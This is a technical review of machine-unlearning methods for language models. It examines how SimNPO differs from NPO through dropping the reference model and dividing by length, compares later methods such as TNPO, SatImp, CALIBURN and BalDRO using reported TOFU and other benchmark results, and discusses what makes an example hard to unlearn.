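SimNPO's β is far larger than the 0.05 to 0.2 searched for NPO on TOFU, but the values aren't directly comparable because SimNPO's β multiplies an average over the answer's tokens, while NPO's multiplies a sum. When the original model was nearly certain of an answer, log π_ref is close to zero and NPO's weight is approximately 2σ(βnm), where n is the number of tokens and m is their average log-probability under the current model. For a 30-token answer, NPO at β = 0.1 then has about the same weight as SimNPO at β = 3, apart from SimNPO's extra factor of 1/n. The frozen copy contributes almost nothing to NPO's weight on such answers, so the two methods differ there mostly in how they treat length.

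As β goes to zero, 2σ(βm) goes to 1 and each answer's weight becomes 1/n. SimNPO then becomes gradient ascent with each answer's step divided by its length, whereas NPO becomes ordinary gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues call this limit of SimNPO, with a retain loss added, weighted GradDiff, and they use it to test the effect of length normalization alone. The limit removes the smoothing, so an answer's weight no longer falls as the model forgets it. In their runs on Forget05, forget quality fell towards zero when β was too small.

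The margin γ has the same effect as adding γ/β to the mean log-probability, as if the model were more confident than it is. With γ = 1 and β = 2.5, the three weights in the example rise from 0.975, 0.152 and 0.013 to 1.44, 0.36 and 0.036. SimNPO therefore keeps lowering the probability of answers that it would otherwise barely change. Fan and colleagues searched γ from 0 to 2 and found that, for a given β, a larger γ lowered model utility, and forget quality tended towards zero when γ was too large. Setting γ = 0 consistently gave the best balance between the two.

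This is the opposite of the result in preference training, where removing the margin made SimPO worse. The difference probably arises because SimNPO has no preferred answer. In SimPO, the margin requires a larger gap between two answers, and the model can widen it partly by making the preferred one more likely. In SimNPO, a margin only pushes the probability of the unwanted answer down further.

SimNPO already divides its forget step by the answer's length, so its smaller λ on TOFU doesn't mean that it protects retained knowledge less than NPO does.

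### One training step

A training step with SimNPO goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of forget examples and a batch of retain examples.
2. Run the current model on the forget examples and read off the log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. Average these over each answer to get m, then compute (2/β) log(1 + e^(βm + γ)) and average over the batch.
4. Run the current model on the retain examples, compute the ordinary training loss and multiply it by λ.
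5. Add the two losses, compute the gradient and update the parameters.

Between steps 2 and 3, NPO must also run the frozen copy on the same forget examples to get log π_ref(y|x). No gradient flows through that copy, but a simple implementation keeps its parameters in memory throughout training.

Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference data with eight H100 graphics processors. SimNPO probably saves less time relative to NPO in unlearning, because DPO runs the frozen reference model on both answers in every pair, while NPO runs it on the forget examples but not on the retain examples.

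Careful programming can remove most of the overhead of a reference model. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO could match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately from training. Singh and colleagues, whose method compares the model with a frozen copy on the retain set, note that the frozen outputs can be computed once and stored on disk. NPO needs even less storage, only one number for each forget answer, or 200 numbers for Forget05. Efficiency is therefore a minor reason to prefer SimNPO.

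### Does anything keep the model near its starting point?

SimNPO computes its forget loss from the current model alone. Singh and colleagues argue that this loss does not control how far the model moves from the original. They report that models trained with SimNPO often drift from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss.

Neither NPO's forget loss nor SimNPO's contains a term that preserves the model's behavior on text outside the forget answers. NPO uses the frozen copy of the original model only on those answers, to determine when to weaken the updates. SimNPO bases this on the current model's probability of the answer instead.

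In both methods, the retain loss protects other knowledge. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* by unlearning claims from scientific papers in OLMo and Llama models, with and without a retain set. Without one, the models lost more of the knowledge they should have kept under both SimNPO and NPO, even though NPO uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference. General benchmark scores also dropped, on a broad knowledge test for OLMo and on a commonsense test for Llama. With a retain set, both methods largely preserved these scores.

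SimNPO's loss is bounded, which gives some further protection. With γ = 0, m can't rise above 0, so the loss on an example always lies between 0 and (2/β) ln 2, which is 0.55 at β = 2.5. Making one forget answer less likely can therefore never reduce its loss by more than that, however much damage this does elsewhere, whereas gradient ascent can keep reducing its loss without limit.

A bounded loss doesn't stop the parameters from moving, because the weight never reaches exactly zero. Fan and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original model and the models each method produced on Forget05. The divergence grew roughly logarithmically with the number of steps for NPO and SimNPO, and much faster for gradient ascent. So dropping the frozen copy did not make SimNPO diverge faster than NPO. This is reassuring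 but limited evidence, because training on the forget set is meant to move the model away from the original, and similar divergence could come with different amounts of damage to other abilities.

In preference training, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO stayed reasonably close to the original model without any penalty for moving away from it. They credit a small learning rate, preference data covering many subjects, and the general ability of language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, but they saw no such collapse with proper tuning. In unlearning, a forget set about a handful of authors covers few subjects, so the retain set has to supply the variety.

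This may be what went wrong in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. On the obscure historical facts, they weighted SimNPO's retain loss eight times as heavily as its forget loss, and the model still became much worse at ordinary requests. On facts about famous people, they weighted the retain loss one eighth as heavily as the forget loss, and SimNPO kept nearly all of its general quality. A weak retain term therefore can't explain the failure. The training answers for the historical facts were single names, dates and places, so neither loss gave the model practice in writing longer text. NPO also lost much of its quality in that experiment, despite its frozen copy. Asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of *The Shining*, the NPO model just repeated the title, while the SimNPO model gave a one-sentence summary without the snark.

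### Versions of SimNPO in later papers

Procedures called SimNPO differ in more than their fine-tuning. For example, the retain coefficient ranges from 0.05 in the TOFU search by Fan and colleagues to 8 in the experiment on historical facts. Paul and colleagues also compare a version with no retain loss, which is closer to a test of the forget loss than to the method Fan and colleagues proposed.

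In *LACUNA*, a benchmark that plants synthetic personal data in known parameters of a model, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) write the margin γ as δ and allow any value from 0 upwards. They otherwise describe the weight in the same way, as depending on the current model's probability for the answer and not on a ratio to the reference. Singh and colleagues note that in practice γ is often 0. A positive margin makes unlearning more aggressive and risks a greater loss of utility, so results from a run that uses one don't carry over directly to the default.

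## Do the gains come from dropping the reference model or from dividing by length?

SimNPO removes NPO's reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. Fan and colleagues attribute NPO's faults to the reference model, but showing that its removal helps requires making one change without the other. Making or omitting each change gives four possible losses, and researchers have fully tested only two of them on unlearning.

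| | Log-probability summed over the answer | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| **With reference model** | NPO: forget quality 0.79 on Forget05 | No direct test |
| **Without reference model** | Only the limit β = 0, which is GradDiff: forget quality near zero | SimNPO: forget quality 0.99. Its limit β = 0, length-divided GradDiff, does better than GradDiff |

The empty cell is NPO with length division. For an answer of n tokens, its loss would be

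(2/β) log( 1 + [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(β/n) )

and its smoothing weight would be (2/n) σ( β(m − m_ref) ), where m is the current average log-probability per token and m_ref is the same average under the frozen model. No published experiment seems to have run this loss.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, came close. Their method, TPO, uses a language model to pick out the unwanted words in each answer, then minimizes

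−(2/β) log σ( β × average over unwanted words of [z_ref − z_θ] )

where z is the raw score that a model gives a word before scores become probabilities. A second term trains the model to keep the other words. On news articles, TPO's privacy leakage score, which is 0 for a retrained model, was −6, against 110 for NPO and −97 for SimNPO. But TPO also changes which words to forget and works on raw scores, so the result can't show what dividing by length does for NPO.

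### When the reference model matters

On ordinary TOFU answers, the reference model has almost no effect on NPO's weight, because the original model assigns their tokens probabilities close to 1. For a typical 30-token answer at β = 0.1, removing the reference model without adding length division would change the starting weight only from 1 to 0.985. After the answer's log-probability has fallen by 11, the weight is 0.50 with the reference model and 0.49 without it. If SimNPO does better on these answers, the more likely reasons are the division by length, the balance between forgetting and retaining, or the tuning.

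The reference model matters much more when the original model knows only some of the forget answers. Fan and colleagues created this situation by training a model on only half of Forget05. Suppose the model gives each token of an untrained 30-token answer a probability of 0.15. NPO still starts that answer at a weight of 1, but without the reference model the weight would start at 0.007. NPO with length division would start trained and untrained answers of the same length n at the same weight, 1/n, so the missing experiment would be most informative on this split.

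Preference-training studies cover all four combinations of reference model and length division, but their results conflict. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO without length division did worse than DPO, which has a reference model. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that it did better than DPO, with length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 30.5% versus 20.3% for a Mistral model and 42.4% versus 40.2% for Llama 3. *SimPER* (2025) tests the remaining combination, a reference model with length division. Its method trains on perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token, and adding a reference model lowered its scores on most tasks of a public leaderboard and raised them slightly on a few.

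These results may not carry over to unlearning. In preference training, Meng and colleagues found that a model trained without length division learned to give long answers higher likelihoods and did poorly on pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter. Unlearning has no such pairs, so length division serves a different purpose there.

### GradDiff divided by length

To test length division alone, Fan and colleagues compare the limits of NPO and SimNPO at β = 0, which are plain GradDiff and length-divided GradDiff. The reference model has no effect in either limit. On Forget05, length-divided GradDiff had much better forget quality than plain GradDiff. SimNPO beat NPO on both forget quality and utility, and came closest to the retrained model.

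Based on their ablation, Fan and colleagues attribute SimNPO's advantage over NPO in forget quality to dividing by length, although they named the problem after the reference model.

The ablation has a weakness, however. If every answer had n tokens, then

forget loss / n + λ × retain loss = (1/n) × (forget loss + nλ × retain loss)

If every answer had n tokens, dividing the forget loss by length would be the same as multiplying the retain coefficient λ by n, apart from an overall factor that optimizers such as Adam largely cancel. TOFU answers vary in length, so the match isn't exact, but much of the improvement could still come from a stronger retain loss. GradDiff fails by unlearning too much, and a stronger retain loss would slow that. Comparing length-divided GradDiff with plain GradDiff at a λ about thirty times larger would show whether dividing by length helps beyond strengthening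 the retain loss.

### Markov chains

Fan and colleagues' synthetic test uses ten-state Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Retain sequences move mainly among states 1 to 3, a first group of forget sequences (Forget1) moves mainly among states 4 to 6, and a second group (Forget2) among states 7 to 9.

From one of its own three states, a chain goes to each of the three with probability 0.27 and to each of the other seven with probability 0.03. From any other state, it goes to each of the ten states with equal probability.

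They generated 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 of each forget group, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained a GPT-2 model with four layers and four attention heads to predict the next state. Unlearning took 50 steps on batches of four forget sequences, and they mention no retain loss. They chose β for each method by grid search.

Fan and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model's predicted transition probabilities and the true ones. Successful unlearning gives a large divergence on the forget chains and a small one on the retain chains. They call the divergence on the forget chains "forget quality", but it isn't the p-value that TOFU uses. They plotted the two divergences against each other during unlearning.

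| | Length experiment | Memorization experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Retain and Forget1 sequences | 20 states | 20 states |
| Forget2 sequences | 5 states | 20 states, left out of pretraining |
| β for NPO | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| β for SimNPO | 4 | 4 |

In the length experiment, NPO had a worse trade-off than SimNPO on the short sequences, doing more damage to the retain chains to reach the retrained model's forget quality of 0.44. SimNPO's curves for long and short sequences were closer together than NPO's. In the memorization experiment, NPO showed a larger gap between the two forget groups at the same level of damage, so it unlearned either too much on the chains the model had never learned or too little on those it had.

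The memorization experiment comes closest to testing the reference model alone, because all sequences have 20 states and dividing by length only scales every forget step by the same factor. On TOFU, the gradient nearly vanishes for tokens the model predicts with near certainty, which could by itself explain NPO's failure on memorized answers. That doesn't happen here, because a well-trained model never gives a state a probability above about 0.27, and the gradient's size, 2(1 − p), changes only from 1.5 to 1.8 as p falls from 0.27 to 0.10. The larger gap under NPO therefore supports Fan and colleagues' view that the reference model misdirects unlearning effort when memorization varies.

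The β values still differ, though. NPO's β multiplies a sum over 20 states, so a value of 1.0 is equivalent to 20 on SimNPO's scale, where the chosen value was 4. NPO's weights therefore shrank about five times as fast as SimNPO's for each unit drop in the average log-probability. In the length experiment, the same conversion gives NPO SimNPO's value of 4 on the long sequences but only 1 on the short ones. That isolates the effect of length on NPO's temperature quite well, but the two methods still differ both in whether they use a reference model and in whether they divide by length.

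A synthetic test like this can show that a mechanism works as described when nothing else varies, but not how large the effect is in text. The GPT-2 model learned transition rules rather than particular sequences, and the forget chains made up half of the data in the length experiment, compared with 5% in Forget05. The three groups also use separate sets of states, whereas facts about a forgotten author share most of their words with facts about everyone else.

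### One weight for each token

NPO and SimNPO both give every token in an answer the same weight. Weighting each token separately would remove the effect of length on NPO's weight without dividing by length.

Wang and colleagues came to token weights through the dot product with which they measured each training step. They call it the gradient effect, or G-effect:

G-effect = (gradient of R on some data) · (gradient of the unlearning loss)

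where R is the model's ordinary loss. A small step down the unlearning loss changes R by approximately minus the learning rate times the G-effect, which is why negative values are good only on the forget set. The measure is only an approximation, and Wang and colleagues concede that it leaves out the curvature of the loss, which would be expensive to estimate.

Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on other data fell similarly. Wang and colleagues' simplest remedy, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), uses no reference model. It multiplies each token's log-probability by pᵅ, where p is the token's current probability, to counteract the factor 1/p in the gradient.

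They also applied NPO's weight to single tokens. Token-wise NPO (TNPO) minimizes the sum over tokens of w_i log p_i, with

w_i = 2p_i^β / (p_i^β + p_ref,i^β)

where p_i and p_ref,i are the token's probabilities under the current and the frozen model. TNPO keeps the reference model and doesn't divide by length. Its G-effect on the forget set was strongly negative, while its G-effect on other data stayed close to zero. A further version, WTNPO, has both TNPO's β and WGA's α.

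The table shows their results for forgetting 10% of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. Extraction strength measures word-for-word recall.

| Method | Extraction strength, forget set (lower is better) | Extraction strength, retain set (higher is better) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
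| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| WTNPO | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| WGA | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

TNPO did far better than NPO with the reference model still in place, so the reference model can't be the main obstacle in this setting. It doesn't seem to help much either, since WGA did about as well without one. Wang and colleagues recommend WGA because it has only one constant to tune. Their comparison didn't include SimNPO.

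At 5%, TNPO reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.77 to 0.02 but left forget quality the same as before unlearning. Wang and colleagues aim to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, whereas forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one.

### Saturation and importance

*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts weighting schemes by purpose. Saturation weighting emphasizes text the model hasn't yet forgotten and reduces the weight as forgetting proceeds. Importance weighting emphasizes the tokens that carry the meaning, such as the name of a university in an answer about someone's education.

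To test importance, they labeled the key tokens in TOFU by hand and weighted them 0.7 and the other tokens 0.3. To test saturation, they used the weight p/(p + 1). They write that saturation retained more and importance forgot more, but their table for forgetting 1% shows the reverse. With Llama-2-7B, importance weighting left an extraction strength of 0.41 on the retain set and 0.09 on the forget set, while saturation weighting left 0.39 and 0.06.

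By their analysis, NPO and SimNPO both use saturation weighting, since both give small weights to unlikely text, and SimNPO's weights are smoother. They say this contradicts Wang and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that NPO concentrates on key tokens. But NPO has only one weight per answer, so it can't favor some tokens in the answer over others. Wang and colleagues measured which examples NPO favored.

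The key tokens tended to have low probabilities, which suggested a way to avoid labeling by hand. The combined method, SatImp, gives each token the weight

p^β₁ × (1 − p)^β₂

with β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1. The first factor stands for saturation and the second for importance. The weight peaks at p = 5/6, or about 0.83, and a token at 0.99 gets only about a seventh of the peak weight. This departs from the idea that the most strongly memorized text should get the most effort.

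| Llama-2-7B, Forget05 | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.848 | 0.853 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.635 |
| NPO | 0.109 | 0.579 | 0.052 | 0.617 |
| SimNPO | 0.202 | 0.676 | 0.0001 | 0.605 |
| SatImp | 0.003 | 0.688 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.621 |

SatImp removed nearly all the extractable text and retained slightly more than SimNPO. Its forget quality was lower than the original model's, but Yang and colleagues dismiss the metric as unsuited to language models. SimNPO forgot less than NPO on both measures here, so it doesn't always outperform NPO, even on TOFU.

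They also applied saturation weights to single tokens, groups of tokens, whole answers and whole batches. Weighting smaller units gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining, while weighting whole answers or batches led to much less forgetting. SimNPO still has only one weight per answer after dividing by length.

### CALIBURN

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both features most directly. It argues that a frozen reference gives only a small margin where the reference probability is already high, and that the comparison becomes less informative as the model being trained moves away from the reference. This objection concerns frozen models, but SimNPO's comparison point is also fixed, because its weight equals NPO's weight computed on average token probabilities with the reference probability set to 1. *CALIBURN* also criticizes both methods for computing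 the loss on whole sequences.

CALIBURN compares each token's probability with the model's own current probability of producing anything else:

loss = (1/n) × sum over tokens of log( 1 + [p_i / (1 − p_i)]^β )

Training treats the 1 − p_i in the denominator as a constant. Each token's gradient-ascent step then has the weight

(β/n) × p_i^β / [p_i^β + (1 − p_i)^β]

At β = 2, and before division by n, this is 2.0 for a token at 0.99, 1.0 at 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.15.

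Yang and colleagues compared the methods without any retain data. The table shows a Llama-3.2-3B model unlearning the Harry Potter books and a Zephyr 7B model unlearning biosecurity texts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and all scores are percentages.

| Method | Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU | Biosecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 58.1 |
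| NPO | 25.2 | 54.8 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| SimNPO | 6.9 | 51.8 | 27.1 | 47.4 |
| CALIBURN | 2.3 | 52.2 | 28.4 | 51.4 |

SimNPO forgot far more than NPO on both tasks but also lost more general knowledge. CALIBURN's advantage over SimNPO was much smaller. CALIBURN scored 4.6 points lower on Harry Potter knowledge, with almost the same general knowledge. On the biosecurity task, it kept 4 points more general knowledge but forgot slightly less.

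When Yang and colleagues replaced the books with 132 question-and-answer pairs of about 30 tokens each, both NPO and SimNPO caused much less forgetting. Dividing by length therefore did not prevent the drop for SimNPO. The pairs also contain far less text, which could account for part of this.

An ablation of CALIBURN on the same pairs bears on the missing cell. The full method lowered the Harry Potter score to 0.7. A variant that compared each token with the frozen model, and still averaged over the answer, lowered it only to 21.2, and a variant with a single term per answer, divided by length, lowered it to 35.0. General knowledge stayed within 1.4 points of the original in all three.

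If the single-term variant uses the probabilities of whole answers, its loss is almost the same as SimNPO's. The probability of a whole answer is usually tiny, so 1 minus it is close to 1 and the loss reduces to log(1 + e^(βm)), which is SimNPO's loss without the factor 2/β. If so, a loss that kept the reference model and weighted tokens individually produced more forgetting than a reference-free loss with one weight per answer.

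The ablation is also evidence against the reference model, since replacing it with the model's own current probability took the score from 21.2 to 0.7. But the two losses respond differently to β. At β = 2, once a token's probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.5, the variant with the frozen model gives the token a weight of 0.41, while CALIBURN gives it 1.0. The variant reduces the weight sooner, and a smaller β might have narrowed the gap.

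## What makes an example hard to unlearn, and does SimNPO's weighting track it?

In arguing against NPO, Fan and colleagues assume that some examples are harder to forget than others, and that length or memorization shows which. Examples do differ in difficulty, as an experiment in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) illustrates. After GPT-Neo models unlearned 32 passages of 200 tokens each that they had been able to recite, the average memorization score fell to the level typical of unseen text, but the scores of individual passages still varied widely.

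It is less clear that length and memorization identify the hard examples, partly because researchers define "hard" in different ways. Fan and colleagues call an example easy if the original model already assigns it a probability almost as low as it should have after unlearning. Other researchers measure difficulty by how many updates an example needs, what the model retains after unlearning, or how well a model that never saw the text can predict it.

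SimNPO's weight serves as its estimate of how hard an example is to unlearn, and it combines the answer's current mean log-probability with its length. On TOFU, length dominates at first, and Fan and colleagues' plots show short answers getting larger weights for the first two epochs before the weights even out.

### Perturbing the parameters

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, borrowed an idea from research on memory: minor brain injuries tend to disrupt recent memories and spare old ones. Their Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) adds a little random noise to all of a model's parameters and records how far an example's log-probability moves:

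MRD = | average over noise δ of Σ_t [log p_t(θ) − log p_t(θ + δ)] / log p_t(θ) |

Here p_t is the probability of the example's t-th token. A small value of the measure means that the noise barely affects the example, which should make it hard to unlearn. In practice, the measure is the sum of the relative changes over the tokens, averaged over 200 draws of noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵.

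To test MRD, they unlearned ten examples each from TOFU and a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and counted the updates needed to reach the same stopping point. The counts agreed with the MRD values, and different methods ranked the examples in roughly the same order. Difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the example than on the method, although ten examples per benchmark is a small sample and SimNPO wasn't among the methods tested.

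Examples that were frequent or had a high initial probability had low MRD, meaning they were harder to unlearn. Complex sentences and rare words made examples easier to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) supports the result on frequency. In GPT-2 models trained from scratch on invented biographies, the biographies that appeared more often in training were harder to unlearn, and facts in OLMo-7B showed a similar trend.

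Feng and colleagues list length normalization among MRD's features, but the formula still sums over tokens, so longer answers tend to get a higher MRD and count as easier to unlearn. This matches Fan and colleagues' assumption about length but isn't evidence for it, because it results from how MRD is computed.

The formula also doesn't obviously imply that confident predictions are hard to forget. If the noise affects only a token's raw scores, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens, the average fall in log-probability is roughly proportional to 1 − p², where p is the token's probability. Dividing by the size of log p gives 2.0 for a token at p = 0.99 and 0.5 for one at p = 0.15, so the memorized token is easier to forget under these assumptions. The opposite result in their experiments must come from how the parameters produce the raw scores.

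Feng and colleagues also used MRD to choose which forget examples to train on, aiming to take easy ones first. Adding this to NPO raised the average forgetting score on TOFU from 0.936 to 0.946 and average utility from 0.773 to 0.801. However, their printed sampling probability is proportional to 1/MRD, which favors hard examples, so it is unclear which order produced the gain. If it was easy-first, the result would contradict the idea that hard examples need extra effort from the start.

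### Tracing the model's circuits

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked at circuits, the connections between a model's components that matter for a given prediction. They find a circuit by estimating how much the output would change if they altered the signal passing along each connection. Their difficulty score takes four steps:

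1. Search for a small group of forget examples whose loss ends up high after unlearning (easy) and another whose loss stays low (hard). Repeat with five random seeds and keep the examples that recur.
2. Find the circuit of each group in the original model.
3. Find the circuit of the example to be scored, and measure its similarity to the easy circuit, s_E, and to the hard circuit, s_H.
4. Compute (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)].

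The score is 0 when an example's circuit matches the easy one and 1 when it matches the hard one. Easy examples mostly used connections in the early and middle layers, and many of these connections were shared between examples. Hard examples depended more on late layers that feed directly into the output, and their connections varied more.

Cheng and colleagues then selected easier and harder forget sets from TOFU and ran each method with unchanged settings. The table shows each method's unlearning effectiveness, which is higher when the model's answers overlap less with the answers it was meant to forget. UNDIAL trains a model towards an adjusted copy of its own predictions.

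| Method | Default set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

Hard sets lowered scores by 14.1 points on average, and easy sets raised them by 3.3. Cheng and colleagues refer to five methods, but these averages match the four methods in their table.

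SimNPO lost 17.6 points on the hard set, almost as much as NPO, which lost 18.3. If its weighting emphasized these hard examples enough, SimNPO should have lost clearly fewer points than NPO. GradDiff, which doesn't weight examples by difficulty, lost 10.2, but that comparison is less informative because GradDiff had forgotten less to begin with.

The score depends on unlearning more than Cheng and colleagues suggest when they describe it as available beforehand. Finding the two groups takes repeated unlearning runs, and the hard group consists of the examples that a GradDiff-style loss failed to remove. The experiment does show that examples with circuits similar to the hard group's also resist other methods. When Cheng and colleagues used UNDIAL's loss to find the groups, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.76.

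### Memorization as a predictor

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, measured memorization and difficulty separately. They trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model to translate between English and German, with sets of 512 extra sentence pairs that it saw 1, 10 or 100 times. They trained other models without these pairs. For each example x, with f(x) the probability a model gives it:

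difficulty = −log f(x) under the model that never saw x

memorization = log f(x) under the original model − log f(x) under the model that never saw x

Memorization and difficulty correlated weakly for examples seen once and strongly for those seen 100 times. This is partly due to their definitions. When a model has seen an example so often that it is nearly certain of it, the first term of memorization is close to zero, leaving the difficulty.

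"Difficulty" here means that the text is hard to guess, not that it is hard to unlearn. Gradient ascent even gave a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality on the harder examples. Baluta and colleagues also planted random ten-character strings. Unlearning these took more steps than unlearning ordinary sentences but damaged translation much less, so slower forgetting doesn't necessarily mean more damage.

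TOFU resembles the case of heavy repetition, because the original model gives nearly every answer a probability close to 1 per token. How far an answer's probability must fall then depends on the retrained model. Suppose the original model gives two 20-token answers a probability of 0.99 per token, while the retrained model would give one answer 0.5 per token and the other 0.05. Their log-probabilities then have to fall by about 14 and 60, respectively. Both NPO and SimNPO start with equal weights on the two answers, because neither method's weights use the retrained model's probabilities.

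Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most unlearning methods had more difficulty removing memorized examples from image classifiers. They measure memorization by how much including an example in the training data raises the model's chance of labeling it correctly. If the chance doesn't rise, the original model already behaves on that example like a model retrained without it, so there is little to unlearn. The most memorized images tend to be atypical or mislabeled, whereas Feng and colleagues found that frequent text was harder to unlearn. Both results can hold, because repetition makes a model confident in a text, and atypical text is hard to predict without training on it.

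### Agreement with SimNPO's weight

| Measure | Hard examples | Relation to SimNPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| MRD | Frequent, initially probable, and short by construction | Same direction for probability and length |
| Circuit score | Those that rely on late layers | No relation to length; log-probability untested |
| Memorization | Those the retrained model would find unlikely | Same direction only if the original model's confidence varies |

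Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between SimNPO's weights and any of these scores. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose circuit-based score had a correlation of −0.02 with input length and −0.27 with a difficulty scale based on MRD. Examples that look hard by the circuit-based score therefore tend to look slightly easy by MRD, so no single weight could follow both closely.

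The lack of a link between length and difficulty undermines the claim that long answers are easier to unlearn, but dividing by length may still be justified. If length doesn't predict difficulty, the extra unlearning effort that long answers get from having more tokens is arbitrary. Length normalization removes it, which makes the weighting neutral to length but doesn't make it track difficulty.

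The log-probability part of the weight has better support. Examples with high initial probability tended to have low MRD, and a model that has memorized only some of its forget set is more confident on the examples it memorized. The exception is a fact that the model knows well without being confident in any one wording.

### BalDRO

*BalDRO* (Shao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to examples that lag behind during training, instead of trying to predict which will be hard to unlearn. It starts from the observation that examples with similar perplexity before NPO soon diverge, so training until the slow ones are forgotten over-forgets the fast ones.

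The method uses distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case within a range of possible data distributions. An inner step looks for the reweighting Q of the forget set that makes the average forget loss as large as possible, as long as its KL divergence from equal weights stays below a limit. An outer step updates the model to reduce that worst-case loss. There are two versions:

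- BalDRO-G trains on the half of each batch with the highest forget loss.
- BalDRO-DV uses a formula for the best Q, in which example i gets a weight proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), where ℓ_i is its forget loss. The training loss becomes τ log(average of exp(ℓ_i/τ)).

As τ grows, the weights become equal and the method reduces to ordinary training. As τ approaches zero, only the worst example counts. Shao and colleagues got the best forget quality at τ = 2.

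The effect of BalDRO-DV's weighting depends on the scale of the loss. With NPO at β = 0.1, suppose one answer's log-probability has fallen by 5 and another's by 50. Their losses are 9.5 and 0.13, so at τ = 2 BalDRO-DV gives the first answer 107 times the weight of the second, which multiplies the factor of 56 from NPO's own weights. SimNPO's loss at β = 2.5 never exceeds 0.55, so at the same τ BalDRO-DV can change the relative weight of two answers by a factor of at most 1.32.

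The table shows forget quality on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The numbers in brackets, derived from the p-values, are the largest gaps between the unlearned and retrained models' truth-ratio distributions, counted in answers.

| Method | FQ, 1% (gap out of 40) | FQ, 5% (gap out of 200) | Utility, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.77 (6) | 0.63 (15) | 0.578 |
| NPO + BalDRO-G | 0.92 (5) | 0.71 (14) | 0.613 |
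| NPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.99 (4) | 0.96 (10) | 0.582 |
| SimNPO | 0.40 (8) | 0.47 (17) | 0.564 |
| SimNPO + BalDRO-G | 0.58 (7) | 0.71 (14) | 0.565 |
| SimNPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.58 (7) | 0.87 (12) | 0.592 |

Every variant improved on its base method, but at 1% the improvement is one or two answers out of 40. Extraction strength on the forget set also fell, from 0.098 to 0.059 for NPO with BalDRO-DV and from 0.085 to 0.052 for SimNPO.

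A method that keeps the reference model achieved the highest forget quality, so uneven forgetting can be reduced without removing that model. Plain SimNPO did worse than plain NPO, though the tuning may have contributed. Shao and colleagues searched retain coefficients from 0.25 to 2, whereas Fan and colleagues' range for SimNPO ended at 0.25.

Rebalancing can also overshoot. On news articles, BalDRO-DV cut SimNPO's word-for-word recall from 0.38 to 0.18, but it moved the privacy leakage score from −100, about the same as the original model's, to +100, past the ideal of 0.

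### Should effort follow harm instead?

Wang and colleagues' ideal weighting would prioritize examples whose unlearning removes a lot of the target knowledge and does almost no damage to other knowledge. Even small damage matters because it accumulates over the unlearning steps. Under this view, NPO's tendency to favor examples that are safe to unlearn is a strength, and a method that gives the most weight to resistant examples may be focusing on those whose unlearning does the most harm.

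Cheng and colleagues' results give some support to this concern. Unlearning the hard sets reduced both performance on retained data and general knowledge by 2.4 points more than unlearning the default set did. Baluta and colleagues' results point the other way, but they used a different definition of difficulty.

Much of the harm from unlearning falls on text that resembles the forget set. Baluta and colleagues found that gradient ascent on one set of sentences also made the model forget similar training sentences, but barely affected similar sentences it had never trained on. Zhao and colleagues found that unlearning became harder the more the forget and retain sets overlapped in the model's internal representations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) confirms the pattern in language models and proposes sampling the retain examples closest to the forget set more often during training. This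 protects vulnerable knowledge through the retain loss, without changing the weights on forget examples.

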